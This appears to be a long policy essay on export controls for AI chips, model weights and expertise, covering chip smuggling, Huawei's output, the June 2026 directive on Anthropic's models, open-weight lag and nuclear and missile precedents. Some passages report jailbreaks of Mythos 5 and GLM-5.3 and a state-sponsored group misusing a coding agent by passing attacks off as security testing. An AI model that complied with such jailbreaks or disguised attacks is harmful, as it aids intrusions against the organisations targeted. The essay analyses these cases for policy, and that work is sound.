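Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the controls and that the diversion happened several customers down the supply chain.

The largest known case involves servers from the American company Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that used brokers to send them on to China. The indictment traces only about $510 million worth of the servers to China, but indicates that most of the rest went there too.

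The second-largest case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. According to press reports used by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang testified that customers often left computers in their boxes for months, which might explain part of the gap. He also testified that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look in all the boxes. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and that the Justice Department is still investigating. Megaspeed says it follows the law.

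Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power had been smuggled into China. It first added up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sold. Combining the two methods gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China. The 90 per cent interval was 290,000 to 1.6 million.

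That interval may still be too narrow. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total, and nobody has proved either in court. Epoch AI's figure for the share of smuggling that investigators detect is also little more than a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The two estimates roughly agree, but this is weak evidence because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

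Trade statistics provide more independent evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ somewhat, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by bookkeeping.

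Epoch AI notes that banned chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. This markup is a direct measure of how much the controls raise costs for smugglers' customers, and the missile record contains no equivalent. The penalty is small because training costs are falling fourfold a year. A buyer who could get as many chips as it wanted at double the price would be delayed by only about six months.

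### Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million in 2026. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Nvidia's would equal about 23 million. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic at half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

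Much of Huawei's output so far has relied on foreign parts. When investigators took apart its leading chip of 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large quantities of both. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that China will make enough high-bandwidth memory that year for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory.

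Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Epoch AI does not expect this to close the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia soon. It projects that if Huawei has only Chinese memory, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two advantages shows that Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much compute as Huawei in 2028.

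The equipment controls cause much of the growing gap in chip quality. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines. Its best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei compensates by putting more silicon into each chip and linking more chips together. One of its systems connects 384 chips, while a comparable Nvidia rack connects 72. Buyers got around the supercomputer limits in the same way, but Huawei's clusters need much more power and many more scarce chips.

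Forecasts of Chinese output have been too low before. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000 Huawei chips for 2025, half of what Epoch AI now thinks the company made. Much of the difference probably came from the foreign stockpile, which Huawei cannot use again. The forecast is still uncertain because it depends on how quickly Chinese engineers learn to stack memory.

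### China's share of compute and the lag in models

China has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what those companies can use.

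The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the United States leads by six to nine months and has roughly seven times as much compute. That lead is a commentator's estimate, but it fits a measurement that Epoch AI published in early 2026. Epoch used an index built from many benchmarks and found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

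The delay formula predicts a lag of roughly this length. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China's compute grows at that rate and algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, a country with a seventh of the compute is about a year behind. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, it is just under nine months behind. The actual lag may be a little shorter because Chinese developers can learn from American models and methods. The calculation assumes that a country's total compute determines the quality of its best model, which is only roughly true.

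The controls did not cause the whole sevenfold gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even in an open market. Nobody knows how many more they would have bought without the controls. The full million H200s that the January 2026 rule might have allowed would have increased China's compute at the end of 2025 by about 50 per cent. By the same formula, this would have shortened the lag by about two months. The controls since 2022 have presumably kept out more than a million chips, so their full effect on the lag is larger, but probably still a matter of months.

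### What falling cost does to chip controls

A Chinese company can get compute in several ways. The table compares their costs and shows how long the extra cost of each would delay the company if training costs fell fourfold a year and the company could buy as much compute as it wanted.

| Source of compute | Price per unit of processing, compared with unrestricted buyers | Delay from price alone | What limits the quantity |
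|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | About the same (assumed) | None | American licences, since November 2026 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 1.5–2 times (Epoch AI) | 4–6 months | Enforcement |
| Licensed H200s | 2.6 times (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 8 months | American cap and Beijing's import licences |
| Huawei's Ascend 950 | 3.4 times, at an assumed price of $20,000 (Epoch AI) | 11 months | Memory and chipmaking equipment |
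| H20s | 5.2 times (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 14 months | Beijing's import restrictions |

None of these price penalties would hold a rich company back for long, so the quantity limits matter much more. Renting was a large gap in the controls because it carried almost no price penalty and, until recently, had no quantity limit.

Limits on the number of chips also become less effective as chips improve, because each smuggled chip provides more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 1.7 times as many chips to China in 2025 as in 2024, but three times as much computing power, because they had switched to newer chips.

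The threshold in the November 2026 rule will become outdated, as the supercomputer limits did, unless officials keep revising it. Its 12 million units of processing performance equal 760 H100s or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which cost about $9 million at roughly $40,000 each. If hardware keeps improving at the recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, the same amount of compute will cost little more than $1 million in five years. The threshold, which now affects large data centres, would then affect ordinary businesses.

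Meanwhile, the models that a developer can train just below the threshold will keep improving. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over six months. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that poses systemic risk. If algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, a run of that size in three years' time would produce a model that would take 20 times as many operations to train today. Officials could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then catch ever weaker models and many more harmless customers. With the supercomputer limits, officials did the opposite: they raised the limits to spare ordinary customers and gave up on controlling the original danger.

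Falling cost does much less to reduce the advantage of having more chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this advantage becomes more valuable as AI improves. With more compute, a country can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, which speeds up development of the next models. It can also put more AI workers into its economy or armed forces. Developers also keep paying for training, because they retrain their models as methods and data improve. Chip controls are therefore more useful against a rival state than against a small group that needs only one copy of a model to plan an attack.

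### Holding China back or spurring it on

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The production figures support the claim about Huawei. Chinese companies have also paid smugglers up to twice the normal price, rented chips across South-East Asia and settled for the weak and expensive H20. They would probably not have done this if they had enough good chips at home.

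Critics reply that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and guaranteed it customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip development sped up as American controls tightened, and that the scarcity of chips probably encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, of which DeepSeek's are the best known. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had more than half of the domestic market by July 2026, although Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia similarly argued that if it could not sell to China, Chinese companies would come to depend on a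 Chinese supplier.

The critics are probably right that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips. It is less clear how much they increased supply, because Beijing already wanted independence and had been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022. Relaxing the controls has not reversed the effect. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing restricted both. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much processing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026, but Beijing would apparently rather leave them in storage than let Huawei lose customers to them.

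In a small precedent for controls on AI chips, the United States refused in the late 1980s to sell India a powerful Cray computer and offered a weaker one. India then set up a state research centre, which by 1991 had built its own supercomputer from British processors that anyone could buy. Indians often cite this as a case of denial that backfired, but India became independent only in designing supercomputers, not in making the chips inside them.

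Huawei was in a similar position while it could use TSMC's dies and Korean memory. Whether the chip controls backfire now depends largely on the equipment controls. As long as China cannot make enough memory or print denser chips, extra demand mostly raises prices and lengthens waits for Huawei's products. If Chinese companies learn to build the machines they lack, the profits and experience from a protected home market will help them expand quickly, and the United States will lose its customers and its influence.

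Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030, and thinks Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. Even on that forecast, Huawei would be selling chips in 2030 about as good as those Nvidia sold in 2026 or 2027.

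## Controls on model weights and on access to models

Controls on model weights have to stop every leak, because a single leaked copy can be duplicated for everyone. Chip controls can still work if some chips are smuggled, since each one adds only a little to what a country can train and run.

### Expensive to make, almost free to copy

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training a frontier model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

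Running the model costs more. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding GLM-5.3 takes at least four of them, worth about $100,000. Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 18 H100s even at half a byte per parameter. Few individuals would buy that much hardware, but a criminal gang could, and cloud companies rent it by the hour.

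Publishing a model's weights immediately spares everyone else the cost of training it, much as satellite navigation suddenly made accurate missile guidance cheap.

Publication is also permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

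### Theft, export and use

A government can try to prevent the theft of a model's weights, require the developer to get a licence before sending them abroad, or restrict who may use the model while the developer keeps the weights.

The other two controls depend on security against theft, because stolen weights can be used without a licence. Security is difficult because a developer with many customers has to keep copies of the weights on many servers. Falling costs also help thieves. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March 2026 that the best public AI models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, such models had made almost no progress. A leading AI company is presumably much better defended than the simulated network, but at that price an attacker can afford many attempts.

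Export licences for weights mainly affect where a developer can keep copies. For example, an American company that wants to serve customers from a data centre in the Gulf may have to send its weights there, where local staff or a foreign government might take them. A licensing officer can refuse the licence or require better security first.

A supplier that restricts use has more control than a missile exporter had, because it can see what a customer is doing and cut off access. But it has to know who the customer is. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The group passed the attack off as defensive security testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the case as evidence that attackers can misuse closed models through ordinary commercial accounts.

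### What happened to encryption controls

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption because adversaries could use it to keep their communications secret. American companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in about eight days by trying possible values on ordinary workstations. The limit was going out of date for the same reason as the limits on supercomputers. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy encryption that outsiders could break with ordinary computers.

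Strong encryption was spreading despite the export controls. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, published its source code as a printed book, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. Pressure from industry helped end most of the controls by 2000.

The encryption precedent fits open-weight models well, because they too are files that anyone can pass on, but it fits closed models badly. A competent programmer in any country could write a strong encryption program from the published mathematics. Nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from a description, so a competitor has to train its own model. Sellers of encryption also had to hand over the program, whereas an AI company can sell the use of a model without giving away the file.

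A closed model can stay scarce for longer than encryption could, but only until someone steals its weights or publishes an equally good model.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 was the first to put model weights under export control. It created a classification, ECCN 4E091, that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but not open-weight models. The rule gave eighteen close allies preferential access and placed near-total restrictions on countries under arms embargoes. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so nobody knows how well the control on weights would have worked.

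The threshold would probably have become less effective over time. If algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ by December 2026.

Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, took 6.6 × 10²⁵. GPT-5 nevertheless scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general capability. By those compute estimates, which Epoch calls speculative, the rule would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5. In January 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same as Grok 4 after training with roughly a hundredth of the compute.

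### The Fable and Mythos directive

The US government's next attempt named particular models instead of setting a threshold. It came after AI models became much better at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a computer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. Anthropic, the researchers' employer, announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

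In June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a limited group of users.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which requires one firm to get a licence without a published rule that applies to everyone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even an employee in the United States. The press reported that an American company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the model's safeguards (a jailbreak) and use its full hacking abilities.

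Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and turned off both models for everyone that day. Many of its customers had built Fable into their own software, which sent requests to the model automatically. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company could break the rule if its software forwarded a request from a foreign employee. Customers using the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access.

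Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, disputed the reason for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company conceded that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

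The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic added filters to block more cybersecurity tasks and promised the government access to future models before their release. The filters also flagged some routine programming requests, which Anthropic sent to an older model. It was not clear which of these changes persuaded officials.

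An export licence was an odd tool for this problem because American criminals could use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals could. A rule based on nationality would not have removed the danger even if Anthropic had been able to apply it. In practice, the directive worked as a product recall and ended after Anthropic changed the product.

### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown doubts that the Commerce Department had the authority it claimed. The department had previously treated software, source code and, in the 2025 rule, weights as exportable items, but not access to a running model. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the supplier hands over no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that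 some legislators thought it lacked that power.

The department cited two legal grounds: its authority to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about such users, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require licences for every foreign person in the world, including Canadians and Britons. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal powers.

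Unlike a compute threshold, an order that names specific models cannot go out of date. But the government published no criteria, so other developers could not tell which of their models might be named next. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish the technical features that concern it, but officials would then have to update that list as models improved.

Since June, the US government has relied more on agreements with developers. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the first letter, set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to cooperate on releasing frontier models. On the day of the partial exemption, a second developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's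 voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but apparently not open-weight ones.

### How allies reacted

The first letter made no exception for allies. The French president responded that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to GPS, because other countries, including American allies in Europe, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems.

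Few countries could train their own frontier AI models, because they would have to keep up with training costs that rise every year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could instead run existing models on its own hardware for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It could license an American model or download an open-weight one, which no foreign government could switch off.

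The best of those open-weight models are Chinese, so a control meant to limit who can use American AI gives allies a reason to use Chinese AI. Relying on Chinese models is also risky, because Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future ones, though it could not take back models that other governments had already downloaded.

### How far behind open models are

Controls on a closed model lose most of their effect once an equally capable open model appears. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long this takes. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index to when the open model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears, so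 by 3 December it was 93 days.

Open models are further behind closed models in hacking. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October 2026, Barry used different tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

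| Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, best open model in December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| General, best American open model in December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months | Raschka |
| General, average from January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
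| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

Open models seem to be a few months behind closed ones and improving about as fast, but it is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so its later result was an improvement, but Barry's figure for the newer model is no better. On Raschka's general measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

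These figures compare models that the public can use. Developers may have had stronger models in private before they released them, in which case the open models are further behind what the leading companies have. Published scores may also overstate the Chinese models' abilities. In November 2026, VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reported that new tests by the company Artificial Analysis suggested these models were weaker than previously estimated.

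### The Kimi K3 assessment and GLM-5.3

An average lag says little about whether a model has reached a particular dangerous ability. British and American government evaluators looked for one in July 2026, when Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but not yet published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.)

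ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, into a working attack. It covers 41 flaws and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. Kimi K3 never reached the final step, arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

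The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

The evaluators turned off the closed models' main safeguards to measure their full abilities, so an ordinary customer could have done less with them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and setting off an alarm had no consequences. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence.

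The finding about code execution was soon out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and by September Fasano and colleagues had found that it could build complete exploits by itself. They got around its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, but their account of the model's ability fits other results. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading closed models did better.

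GLM-5.3 may not have caught up with Mythos Preview, although Fasano and colleagues imply that it had. Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of about February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But a model can be weaker than an earlier one on average and still do some of the tasks that made the earlier one alarming. For a control aimed at one specific danger, the date when an open model can first do the relevant task matters more than the model's average performance.

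### Chinese models in American companies

Open models are also spreading because they are cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a comparison with an older Anthropic model, it paid $12.50 for that model and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March.

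Reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open models divided the industry in July 2026. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The same week, OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to officials. A letter on behalf of 179 startup founders and companies proposed distinguishing services that a Chinese company operates from Chinese weights that an American company runs on its own servers. This is sensible, because Beijing cannot read the data or switch the model off when an American company runs it. The weights could still contain hidden flaws, and a company that builds its products around them will depend on China for the next version.

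A domestic ban on using Chinese models would not stop attackers from downloading them, and it could deprive defenders of useful tools. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

### Restraint when another supplier publishes

The MTCR's members faced a version of this problem when China and North Korea sold missiles that the members had refused to sell. Each missile went only to its buyer, but any government or criminal gang can download a model the day Z.ai publishes it.

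A supplier that withholds a model therefore gains time only until somebody publishes an equal one. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, three days before the Commerce Department's letter. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher general score than Fable 5 when its weights came out on 4 November. Even if the government had kept Fable from all foreigners indefinitely, they could have downloaded a model at least as capable in general less than five months after Fable's release, though they might have waited longer for one as good at hacking.

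A lead of a few months can help defenders. They had about four months with Mythos Preview before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and in that time they fixed flaws that attackers could otherwise have exploited. But a fix protects users only once they install it. In an experiment described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to find ways to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 per version.

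Restraint by the leader may also lengthen the lag, since followers can train their models on the outputs of better ones. Such restraint matters less against a rival state than against criminals. China's developers are only months behind the leaders, while a criminal gang cannot train a comparable model and must wait for someone to publish one.

The companies that publish the best open models could slow the models' spread more directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai also let selected security companies test the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have not published the weights. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the best open model would be Amazon's Ergo,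 which is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agreement with Beijing would therefore delay open models' general ability by about three months, unless American companies also stopped publishing.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing their models' weights. Three days after it launched Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publishing the weights lets a company short of computing power spread its model by letting others run it on their own hardware. If so, American chip controls may be encouraging Chinese companies to publish, though a company trying to catch up would have reason to give its model away even if it had plenty of chips.

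Analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might still decide to stop them if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

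## Controls on algorithms and expertise

A thief who copies a model's weights has a finished model, but one who copies the training instructions still has to train it. How much this protects the developer depends on how much of its knowledge is explicit, meaning that people can write it down in words, symbols or code. Explicit knowledge can spread as soon as someone publishes or steals it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and mostly pass on in person. The usual example is riding a bicycle, because few cyclists could write instructions that would teach someone else to ride.

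### Copying the atomic bomb

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued, in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, that tacit knowledge slows the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1943 physicists understood the principle of an atomic bomb well, and some expected designing one to be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of their hardest problems were practical, such as shaping explosives precisely enough.

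Later bomb programmes struggled even when they had detailed knowledge from Los Alamos. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it but had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. They still had to work out, for example, how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve.

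| Programme | Detailed design from an earlier programme? | Staff who had worked on an earlier bomb? | Years from start to first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Yes | No | 4 |
| Britain | Yes, partly from memory | Yes | 5 |
| France | No sign of one | No | 5 |
| China | No, only fragments | No | About 9 |

These dates, from MacKenzie's chapter, show that a design was not enough. They do not show how many years the missing skills added, because each country also had to produce the plutonium or uranium. They also do not show that experienced staff saved time. Britain had both the design and experienced staff, yet it took longer than the Soviet Union and as long as France, though it gave the work less priority than Stalin did.

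Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a slightly better test because it did not have to make its own plutonium or uranium. It could read Los Alamos's documents, but its first two bombs failed in 1953. This test is also imperfect, since Livermore was deliberately trying a new design.

Some evidence points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, though they did not have to build it. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

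In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis reached a more modest conclusion that fits both sets of evidence. A programme without the right skills fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but probably won't be stopped. The need for tacit knowledge therefore works like a cost penalty that no government has to impose. Controls can help to preserve this penalty by keeping skilled people from moving.

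### Missile engineers in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq recruited thousands of foreign engineers and technicians, according to a document on GulfLINK, the Pentagon's Gulf War website. The CIA reported in 1990 that Iraq had in under three years put up more than 70 buildings for making and testing missile parts, with West European design and technical help. But the agency did not expect Iraq to be able to design its own missiles for at least another five to ten years.

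The parts worth controlling were those Iraq lacked the skills to make. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile*, Iraq told UN inspectors that it had made a complete airframe, warhead and launcher for its version of the Scud. It could not make gyroscopes or turbopumps, which force propellant into the engine. It had ordered 305 turbopumps from the West German firm Thyssen and received at least 35 before customs officials intervened. Seizing the pumps hurt Iraq because its engineers had not yet learned to make them.

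Governments found it much harder to take skills away once Iraq had them. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors destroyed missiles and equipment, but many of the people who had worked on the missiles went on to run the short-range projects Iraq was still allowed. One former inspector said that a new solid-fuel rocket looked like a junior version of the Condor II. Prosecution also came late, and a German court convicted senior officials of H+H, a company that had helped Iraq's missile programme, only in 1994. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* adds that H+H had also arranged for German experts to pass on their knowledge of uranium centrifuges.

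It is unclear how much North Korea's engineers learned from foreign designs and how much from foreign colleagues. Wertz and Lewis (2013), in *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, a profile that Lewis updated in 2024, list three Soviet rocket engines that North Korea has copied. One came from a submarine-launched missile designed by the Makeyev bureau. In October 1992, Russian authorities at a Moscow airport stopped a group of specialists, some of them from Makeyev, from flying to North Korea. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* dates the incident to 1993 and says it involved more than 60 scientists and relatives. It also says intelligence officials later concluded that some of the scientists had reached North Korea anyway and offered blueprints and advice.

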